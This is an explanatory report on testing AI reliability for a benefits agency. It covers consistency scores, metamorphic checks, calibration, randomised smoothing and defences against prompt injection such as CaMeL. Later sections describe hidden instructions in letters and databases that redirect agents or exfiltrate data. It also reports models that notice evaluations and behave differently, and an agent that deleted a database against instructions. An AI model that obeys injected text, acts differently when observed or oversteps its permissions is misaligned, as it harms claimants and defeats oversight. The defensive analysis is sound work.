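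Researchers disagree about how well LLM-42 performs when every request needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues report that it beat SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their test jobs for this case. *CoRun* (2026), which presents a rival system based on padding batches to a fixed shape, reports that LLM-42 was slower than both CoRun and a batch-invariant baseline. Each group tested its own system, and the test jobs differed. Both groups agree that LLM-42 is attractive when only a few requests need repeatable answers. The disputed case would apply to an agency that wanted every decision on a claim to be repeatable.

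### Is determinism desirable?

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that making a language model give the same output every time is often undesirable. They point out that a model assigns probabilities to many possible texts, and that looking at only one reveals little about the rest. They claim that judging a model by a single fixed answer rewards it for memorising tests, hides abilities that show up only over several attempts, reduces many possible lines of reasoning to one, and makes the model look safer than it is. They also warn that if a model is deterministic, an input that works for an attacker once will work every time.

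One experiment covered 17 models and four tests of language understanding. Software rewrote the test questions in three ways that kept the right answer the same, including rewrites meant to confuse a classifier. The researchers then compared a single greedy answer with the majority of ten answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. For each method, they divided the average accuracy on the rewritten questions by the accuracy on the originals. For Claude, the ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with the majority vote. The majority vote also gave a higher ratio for most of the other models.

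This is decent evidence for sampling several answers, but not against determinism. The comparison is between ten answers and one, and a vote may correct some errors whether or not anyone can repeat it. The comparison also treats greedy decoding and batch-invariant computation as the same thing. Greedy decoding removes the sampling, while batch-invariant computation removes only the rounding differences and works at any temperature. LMSYS's version of SGLang accepts a separate seed for each request, so the same input and seed always give the same sample, even above temperature zero. A tester could draw ten answers with ten recorded seeds, take the majority, and get the same result next year on the same setup.

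The concern about safety is stronger. If a model gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 samples, a single run will almost certainly miss it, and even 1,000 independent runs will miss it 37% of the time. But this is a reason to test with many seeds and wordings, which fixed seeds still allow. Fixed seeds also make a harmful answer easier to investigate once it has appeared. Joshi and colleagues call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and for checking new versions against old ones, but they oppose making determinism the default for deployment and evaluation. They would rather keep the probabilities of different answers stable, along with the meaning of what the model says.

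A fixed seed can hide a model's uncertainty from the agency using it. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 73% for a claimant's letter, fixing the seed makes the answer repeatable, but a different seed might have produced "no". An auditor who reran the case with the same seed would get the same answer each time and might conclude that it had a probability near 100%. The agency could avoid this by recording the probability with the answer and sending cases where the probabilities are close to a caseworker.

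## How is consistency between inputs and outputs tested?

An auditor can test how consistent a model is by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the seed or the wording of a letter, and checking whether the output changes. Rerunning a claim with its recorded seed shows only that the computer can reproduce the output. The auditor can also ask questions whose answers constrain each other, or compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. None of these tests requires knowing how the model works inside, and some don't require knowing the right answer.

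### Running the same task again

The simplest test is to give a system the same task several times. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that act as well as write. Suppose the benefits agency has an agent that updates claimants' records with changes they report, and it handles 80% of requests properly. It might fail on the same fifth of requests every time, such as those about a move abroad, or on a different fifth each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, argues that only the first pattern allows a targeted remedy, such as sending those requests to a caseworker.

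Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate the two patterns with a score called outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) × Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, and p_t is the share of runs in which the agent solves task t. A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. An agent that always solves the same 8 tasks out of 10 therefore scores 1, while an agent that solves every task 80% of the time scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, although both average 80%. If a task scores 0.36, two runs of it will have the same outcome 68% of the time.

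Testing with few runs inflates consistency scores. An agent that flips a coin on every task should score 0, but five flips can't split evenly. A 3–2 split scores 0.04, a 4–1 split scores 0.36 and five identical results score 1, so the agent would average 0.2. With 50 runs, it would average 0.02. Rabanser and colleagues use five runs and don't correct for this, so the less consistent agents in their study score somewhat higher than they should.

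An older score, pass^k, comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks that Yao and colleagues released in 2024. Pass^k is the probability that an agent solves a task in all of k independent runs, averaged over the tasks. The table compares the two scores for four imaginary agents.

| Agent | Average success | Outcome consistency | Average result from five runs | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
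| Always solves the same 8 tasks of 10 | 80% | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | 0.36 | 0.49 | 33% |
| Flips a coin on every task | 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 3% |
| Always fails | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0% |

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, but its pass^5 is zero because pass^k counts only success. An agency that wants to leave an agent unattended would care more about pass^k. Outcome consistency is more useful for diagnosing failures, since it doesn't depend on the number of failures.

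Outcome consistency records only whether each run succeeded, so an agent that fails in five different ways still scores as perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues also compare the agent's actions across runs. One measure checks whether it used the same mix of actions in each run, and another checks whether it took them in the same order. A third compares the resources each run used, such as time and money.

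These tests measure ordinary variation. If the bribed technician altered the agent to send one family's payments to his own account every time, comparing repeated runs would show that the agent was consistent but would not expose the tampering.

### Changing the words but not the meaning

Testers can count successes only if they know which outputs are correct, and for many tasks nobody knows. Metamorphic testing, which computer scientists developed in the 1990s, avoids this problem by comparing a program's outputs with each other. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 37 degrees can still check that a program gives the same value for 143 degrees, because the two sines are equal. Similarly, the agency's model should give the same output for the form that lists an income of 900 euros a month and the otherwise identical form that lists 10,800 euros a year.

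*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to language software with a method called CheckList. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as changing the claimant's first name in a letter. In a directional test, the change may move the output in only one direction. For example, adding a sentence about a lost job shouldn't make the model less likely to accept that income has fallen. CheckList also includes simple cases with known answers. Testers use templates to produce many variants of a sentence at once, and the score is the share of cases that fail.

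Rabanser and colleagues treat rewording as a test of robustness and score it differently. They had another model, GPT-4o, write five versions of each instruction in the style of real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. The score is the agent's accuracy on the new versions divided by its accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. This score measures average performance, so it can miss inconsistency. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it had solved before and solve ten it had failed, the agent would still score 1, whereas CheckList's invariance test would detect all 20 changes.

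Either way, the result is reliable only if the rewording keeps the original meaning. If GPT-4o left out a detail, the agent would fail because of the omission. For this reason, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) checked the machine-written paraphrases in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* by hand, but they warn that they may have missed some with a different meaning.

Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person, so no human can check its judgements. It rates each position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of the original and the rotated or mirrored board differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than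 0.5 in 0.09%. The researchers had made the program deterministic, so these differences were not due to chance and would recur every time the test was run.

Serious contradictions were rare in random positions, but a search that kept the positions with the largest disagreements and varied them further found such contradictions more often. With the program at a stronger setting, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, while three runs of the search found them in 0.2% to 0.5%.

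The researchers saw a larger effect in a legal test. A small language model read the facts of 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicted whether the court would find a violation. When the researchers paraphrased a randomly chosen fact, the prediction changed only in cases where the model had been close to undecided. They then looked inside the model to find the fact it weighted most, and paraphrased that one instead. This reversed half of the predictions of no violation and 7% of the predictions of a violation.

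So a system can pass a test with ordinary rewordings even if someone who looks for the right sentence can still easily sway it. The random paraphrases are a fair model of how claimants' letters vary. The targeted ones are closer to manipulation, though they rely on seeing the model's workings, which an outsider rarely could.

### Questions with linked answers

Questions with different meanings can also limit each other's answers. Fluri and colleagues describe this limit with two relations, P and Q. If the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on satisfy P, the correct answers must satisfy Q. If the model's answers to those inputs violate Q, at least one is wrong, even though the tester may not know which.

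The researchers applied this to forecasts of events years away, which nobody could check at the time. They gave sets of linked questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both now several generations old, and scored each set's inconsistency from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 1. They asked each question several times and took the median to reduce the effect of randomness. The table shows the share of sets that scored above 0.2.

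| Check | What the answers must satisfy | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and of its not happening add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Different wordings of a question get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A running total, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, never falls | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

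Repeating identical questions showed that randomness could explain less than a fifth of the large violations in the paraphrase check. The rest came from the wording, so the agency would still have most of the problem if it fixed the random seed.

In another experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects based on their criminal records. For each suspect, the researchers wrote ten altered records that were clearly better or worse than the real one. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. A tester at the benefits agency could likewise add an undeclared second job to a claim and check that the score for likely error doesn't go down. The tester wouldn't need to know the correct score to recognize a drop as a mistake.

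*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten checks and measured inconsistency in all of them by the profit a gambler could make from it. Suppose a model says there is a 60% chance that a claim contains an error and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it contains none. These add up to 110%. Suppose also that there are two tickets, one paying one euro if the claim contains an error and the other paying one euro if it doesn't. If the model treated its probabilities as fair prices, a gambler could sell it both tickets for 1.10 euros. Exactly one ticket would win, so he would pay out one euro and keep ten cents whether or not the claim contains an error.

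Paleka and colleagues use a different betting market, one in which prices move as people trade. If the model gives the event a probability of a and its negation a probability of b, the guaranteed profit is:

V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

If a and b add up to 1, so do the two square roots, and the profit is zero. For 0.6 and 0.5, the profit is about 0.01, which is Paleka and colleagues' threshold for failing the check. The formula is stricter near certainty. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the profit is about 0.057, more than five times as large. This is reasonable, because mistaking a 1% chance for 11% is worse than mistaking 40% for 50%.

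By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks based on questions from forecasting websites and 52% of those based on news articles. The threshold is low enough that some of these failures may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

Paleka and colleagues then tested whether more consistent models also forecast better, using events whose outcomes were known by then. The result depended on the consistency check. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation with forecasting error was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other, so models that broke the rule more also tended to make larger errors. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, and the negative one means that less consistent models forecast slightly better. The study tested only a few models, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and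 more accurate anyway.

A model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, but its answers carry no information. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model related questions and adjusts its answers until they fit together. The forecaster did better on the checks it was built for but not reliably on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering. Its large negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

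This is a good reason not to publish a fixed set of checks and let suppliers train on it. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an opponent choose checks that it expects the model to fail. Even then, as Fluri and colleagues stress, finding no inconsistency doesn't show that the model is consistent.

### Comparing confidence with results

An agency can tolerate a model that is sometimes wrong if the model warns when it is likely to be. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate, and measuring it requires knowing the right answers. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100 after finishing each task. They then grouped the tasks by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate.

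Suppose the model that reads claimants' letters gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first group is right 75% of the time, 15 points below its stated confidence. The second is right 60% of the time, which matches its stated confidence. Weighting each gap by the group's share of all answers gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, the expected calibration error. Rabanser and colleagues subtract this error from 1 to get a calibration score, which would be 0.91 here.

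A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence scores can't help a caseworker decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination. They compare every success with every failure and calculate how often the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent with good discrimination can be useful even if its confidence percentages are wrong, because the agency could accept the half of its answers with the highest confidence and have people check the rest.

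Errors in a test can especially distort measures of predictability. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and is rightly confident will look overconfident because its answer is marked wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 sound tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

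Good calibration on honest claims also doesn't protect against forgery. A model that is right about 90% of clear payslips may report 90% confidence in a forged one that is equally clear, and no one could tell from its record that this payslip is among the 10% it gets wrong.

### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026. Companies have released stronger models since. Most of the evidence concerns agents rather than scoring programs. The agents worked on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require steps such as searching the web and reading files.

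Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so for those models the variation should come from sources other than sampling, such as rounding. Reasoning models don't have that option, so they ran with their usual settings. In further runs, the researchers used the reworded instructions, changed the format of dates and field names in the agents' tools, or made the tools fail on a fifth of calls.

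Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability, an equal-weighted average of scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's narrower range of actions makes steady behaviour easier.

The details are more informative than the average:

- Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better. One possible reason is that a larger model knows more ways to go about a task.
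- Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.
- Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Rewording the instructions did more harm, especially on GAIA.
- Calibration improved clearly in newer models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, though most agents' confidence there was still of little use for picking out failures, and it stagnated or got worse on GAIA.

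Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study that covered 14 models. The published study acknowledges readers who spotted a mistake in how an earlier draft stated the calculation, so this range may no longer hold. If it does, the lowest score isn't far above the 20% that a coin-flipping agent would average over five runs.

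The τ-bench scores also rest on only 26 tasks. If an agent solved one task in four of five runs instead of all five, its outcome consistency would fall by about 0.025. Small differences between two models on this benchmark therefore mean little.

A reviewer on PREreview, a website for reviews of research papers, strongly recommended the earlier version but raised several objections. Equal weights make little sense for a bank that cares far more about harmful errors than about varying costs. Both benchmarks are general, and neither covers fields such as medicine or law. The agents' self-reported confidence can depend on how the request is phrased. An AI model judged how harmful the agents' errors were, and nobody had established how reliable its judgments were.

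These criticisms are fair, but they mostly affect the overall score. The finding that agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail it on another doesn't depend on weights or an AI judge, since τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the correct one. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues raise a different doubt about their conclusion. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but that doesn't necessarily mean it has improved slowly. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think each further tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the last.

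The study does "not evaluate adversarial attacks", which is its most important limit for the claim about manipulation. It covers natural variation and accidental faults. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of real incidents, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's database against instructions. This is plausible but untested, because they matched the measures to the incidents after the event. The incidents they chose were also system failures that involved no attacker.

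Standards bodies also separate the two kinds of test. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) outlines how to apply general software testing to AI. A separate document in the same series covers red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. An agency that asked a supplier only for consistency scores could receive a complete and honest report that did not cover forgers.

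### From the test to the job

Every score so far measures behaviour in a test, but the agency wants to know about behaviour at work. The two can differ if claimants ask for things the testers didn't think of, or if another department changes the format of its records. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that agents can take shortcuts in a fixed test, such as looking up the answers online, which won't help them with a real claimant.

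A harder problem is that some models can detect when they are being tested. Since 2025, AI companies and outside evaluators have reported advanced models whose reasoning, written before they act, includes remarks that a situation looks artificial or is probably an evaluation. Test cases often do look artificial, with invented names and unusually tidy problems, so a model may detect the difference even if no one intended it to. A model that behaves one way in tests and another in actual use could still be consistent within each setting. It would then score well on repeated runs, paraphrases and linked questions, and those scores would mislead the agency about how it behaves in use.

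In principle, a metamorphic test can also detect whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. The tester gives the model the same task twice, once as an obvious exercise and once in the form of real work, and compares the results. But she can't be sure the model treated the second version as real work. Running the system on live claims, with a caseworker approving each action, avoids this problem, but it is slow and exposes real people to the errors that the caseworker misses.

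Test results can still be strong enough to act on. Suppose the agency tests its record-updating agent before release, and the agent changes records it had no permission to touch. The agency can hold the agent back without showing that the trial matched real use, because overstepping its limits under observation is reason enough. If the agent had stayed within its limits every time, the agency would still have to consider whether it would do the same with real claimants.

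## Can a system keep behaving as intended when someone alters its input?

Consistency tests average over many inputs, but a forger needs only one that the system misreads. Suppose the benefits agency's software correctly reads 999 out of every 1,000 slightly altered payslips. An honest claimant with a smudged payslip then has a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will be misread. A forger who tries 1,000 different alterations, each with the same chance, has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. With 5,000 attempts, the chance is over 99%.

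The forger needs a way to check whether an attempt worked, such as a copy of the software or a portal that lets him submit claims repeatedly. With a copy, he can calculate which changes move the output most, which works much better than trying alterations at random. Fluri and colleagues likewise found that a targeted paraphrase reversed legal predictions that random paraphrases had mostly left unchanged.

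The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, separates three security risks for AI agents: attacks by adversaries, hidden behaviour planted in a model, and harm from uncompromised models. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) places its findings on consistency under the third risk. But inconsistency can also help an adversary. Princeton gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts. A customer who kept asking would have a 94% chance of getting the refund within three tries. Repeating the request would not help with a consistent agent, though the agent could still fail on a carefully prepared request.

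### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gives the wrong output. The best-known cases involve neural networks, the type of model behind most image and language software. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) states that an adversary can usually find such an alteration for an image that a neural network classifies correctly.

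Someone might alter a payslip so that a caseworker still sees an income of 1,900 euros but the software reads 900. Making the software robust to small changes can help against this kind of alteration, but not against an ordinary forgery, in which the printed figure is false.

One defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and add them to the training data. Cohen and colleagues called it the most successful practical defence of its time, but testing it can show only that a particular attack failed. Researchers had repeatedly broken similar defences with stronger attacks, so others looked for defences whose robustness can be proved mathematically.

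### Defining local stability

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. A local stability property applies this to one particular input. In symbols, a model f is stable around an input x, up to a distance r, if:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r

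Here x′ is any altered version of the input, and d measures how far x′ is from the original. In ISO/IEC's example, a network correctly classifies an image as a car, and the property might require the network to give the same answer for every rotation of the image by up to five degrees.

Because this property must hold in every case, it is useful against an opponent but hard to establish by testing. Even a four-pixel colour image has about 8 × 10^28 possible versions. Limiting the test to small changes reduces the number, but a real scan still has far too many to check one by one.

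Formal methods replace these checks with mathematical reasoning. An engineer describes the network precisely, states the property and runs a program to look for a proof. The program may find a proof, find a counterexample or reach no conclusion. ISO/IEC acknowledge that such methods can be hard to apply to large networks.

A local proof also covers only the input it was made for, so proving that a system is stable for last year's payslips doesn't guarantee that it will be stable for a new one. A global property holds for all possible inputs, but someone has to be able to state it, which is easier when each part of the input has a meaning, as in ISO/IEC's example of systems that prevent aircraft collisions. For instance, the agency could require that declaring more income never raises the benefit, but a useful rule for the brightness of a single pixel in a scan would be much harder to write.

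### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a local guarantee without analysing the network's inner workings. Other researchers had proposed it before 2019, but Cohen and colleagues proved the largest guarantee possible for the version that uses normally distributed noise. Suppose a classifier reads payslips and sorts them into two classes, income above a limit and income below it. Smoothing works as follows:

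1. The software makes many copies of the scan and adds random noise to every pixel in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ.
2. The original classifier reads each noisy copy.
3. The software counts the answers and returns the most common one. If the vote is too close, it abstains.
4. To calculate a guarantee, the software repeats this with a much larger number of copies. From the count, it works out a cautious lower estimate, p, of how often the winning class comes up.

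For two classes, the smoothed answer is the same for every version of the scan within this distance:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. For p = 0.99, it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16. With the same noise, the radius is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 0.13 for p = 0.6. At p = 0.5, the vote is tied and the radius is zero.

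The formula works because a small alteration shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the cloud stays where it was. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier would lose the most votes from such a shift while still giving the original vote. The worst case turns out to be a classifier whose two classes meet at a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. For an alteration of size δ, its share of votes for the original class would fall to:

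Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a given point. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, an alteration of size 1 could reduce the original class's vote from 99% to no less than 63%, so that class would still win. At a size of about 1.16, its share could fall to 50%, and the guarantee ends.

Random noise therefore makes the final answer more dependable here, although random sampling can make a language model's answers less consistent. The noise helps because smoothing takes many random draws and uses only the majority answer. If a single noisy reading gives "above the limit" 73% of the time, the majority of 100 readings will give the other answer only about once in a million tries.

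### What the guarantee covers, and what it costs

The radius is measured in ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel's brightness. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 allows someone to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by about 3% each. Turning 1,000 pixels from black to white gives a distance of about 32, far outside a radius of 1.16. A payslip scanned at a slight angle can easily differ by that much from a straight scan, even though a person would read both the same way.

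The agency sees only the scan that arrives, which the forger may already have altered. The guarantee is still useful because it covers every scan within a given radius of the one that arrives. If that radius is 1.16 and the forger's alteration was smaller, the original scan would have received the same answer. As with other kinds of consistency, the answer can still be wrong.

The calculated radius also has a small chance of being wrong, because p is estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues limited this chance to 0.1%.

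They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the table gives some of the results. "Guaranteed" is the share of photographs that the system classified correctly with a guarantee out to the given radius. "Unaltered" is its accuracy on the original photographs.

| Radius | Noise (σ) | Guaranteed | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
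| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but also hides more of the picture, so an agency that chose strong protection would misread more genuine payslips. Developers also have to train the original classifier on noisy images, or it may not recognise them.

Calculating a guarantee also takes a lot of computing. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per photograph, which took 110 seconds. Without a guarantee, an answer from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause abstentions by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied. If the agency sent these cases to caseworkers, a person would examine the forged scans, but a large number of them could create a backlog.

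These figures are from 2019 and don't show the best that current methods can do. But in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) still described adversarial examples in computer vision as an open problem after more than a decade of research. They therefore looked for ways to keep a whole system secure even if its model can be fooled.

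### Instructions hidden in a letter

That approach is particularly relevant to the LLM that reads claimants' letters. An LLM receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Someone could include a request addressed to the LLM in a letter, such as to mark the claim as checked. If the LLM is part of an agent that can change records or send messages, it might carry out the request. This is called indirect prompt injection because the instruction comes from a document rather than from the user.

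A guarantee that small changes to the input won't change the output is little help here, because one added sentence can change what a letter means, and honest claimants add sentences too. "I have lost my job" is only five words, but it ought to change the outcome. If the agency required the same output whenever two letters differed by no more than a sentence, the agent would have to ignore the news it is supposed to read.

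*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several defences that work on the model or the text it receives. Developers can train a model to prioritise the user's instructions, or use another model to remove suspicious passages from a document. These measures can make attacks harder, but they don't provide a firm guarantee because they depend on learned behaviour. Developers can also require a person to approve each sensitive action, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones.

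### Deciding the steps before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six designs that limit what an agent can do.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
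|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The LLM picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action it picks, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The LLM fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | The content that passes through those actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate LLM reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
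| Dual LLM | One LLM plans and uses tools without seeing untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools | The content that the second LLM returns |
| Code-then-execute | The LLM writes a program in advance, and ordinary software runs it | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once it has served its purpose, before the LLM writes a reply | The step that used the request |

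In a simple example of plan-then-execute, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add another action or change the address. But it can change what the email says, so the boss might receive a false schedule.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute designs. Suppose a caseworker asks it to read a claimant's letter and update her address if she has moved. CaMeL would handle this in four steps.

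1. A planning LLM sees the caseworker's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program: open the letter, look for a new address and, if there is one, enter it in the address field of this claimant's record.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and opens the letter.
3. A second LLM, which can't use any tools, reads the letter and returns the address.
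4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before every use of a tool, it checks this against the agency's security rules, which might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to see it.

If the letter contains a hidden request to change the claimant's bank details, the request has no effect, because no step in the program involves them. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can take only the steps in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information.

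Predictability limits manipulation in this case. Before the software opens the letter, a caseworker could read the program and know every kind of action that might follow. She could rule out a change to the bank details, even though she couldn't predict the address. The LLMs don't need to be deterministic, because the protection comes from limits on what the system may do.

The security rules in the fourth step matter because a permitted action can still cause harm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares these rules with sandboxing, which confines a program to certain parts of a computer or network. If a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can check where the data in that message came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the system's use of Python, a general programming language, because some Python features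 make it difficult to prove how information flows, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

### When agents pass work to each other

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but organisations increasingly use several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, another sent notifications, and the third coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack, a messaging service. The researchers had placed an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address, and the system did so.

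The database agent and the coordinator both followed their plans. But the coordinator's plan inserted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user, so its planning LLM read the instruction and added an email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted as it passes between agents.

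The paper that proposes multi-CaMeL also argues that this failure isn't limited to one example. If agents can pass on tool results freely, any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source has some request that allows the same failure. To prevent this, multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The software blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data carries a record of where it came from.

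### Task success with and without protection

To test this, the researchers adapted an existing set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks for systems with several agents. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and level of protection. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
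| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Almost all of the successful attacks were against two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as general robustness. The test used a fixed set of attacks, and attacks adapted to the model might do better. They cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model tested.

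The same caution applies to the zeros for multi-CaMeL. For each model, no successes in 949 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, and that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Multi-CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because it prevents an instruction in a document from adding a step to the plan. Every attack that succeeded against the individually protected agents relied on boundary laundering, the failure that multi-CaMeL was built to prevent.

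The protection makes agents less useful. On 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment, with no attack, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for the strongest two. The pattern was broadly similar on the adapted office tasks, of which the models completed an average of 71.7% without protection or attack.

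Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data. If a claimant writes that she has moved in with her sister, an unrestricted agent might look up the sister's claim as well. A CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already allows for it. Agents also sometimes returned data for a nearby period when they couldn't find data for the requested one, and the program that had asked for it continued without detecting the mismatch. For the agency, this could mean assessing a March claim with an April payslip, even when nobody has forged anything.

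### What stays exposed

Hidden text can still influence which of the planned steps an agent takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because the plan already includes every possible path. This is a serious gap for the benefits agency. Suppose the program closes a query if the letter explains the drop in income and otherwise refers the claim to a caseworker. A hidden instruction that gets the second LLM to answer "yes" closes the query, which may be all the attacker wanted.

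The data is exposed too. In the change-of-address example, the attacker can't reach the bank details, but he may be able to get a false address into the record. Security rules can block some uses of untrusted data, but Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any such rules, so their results show only how well it protects the plan.

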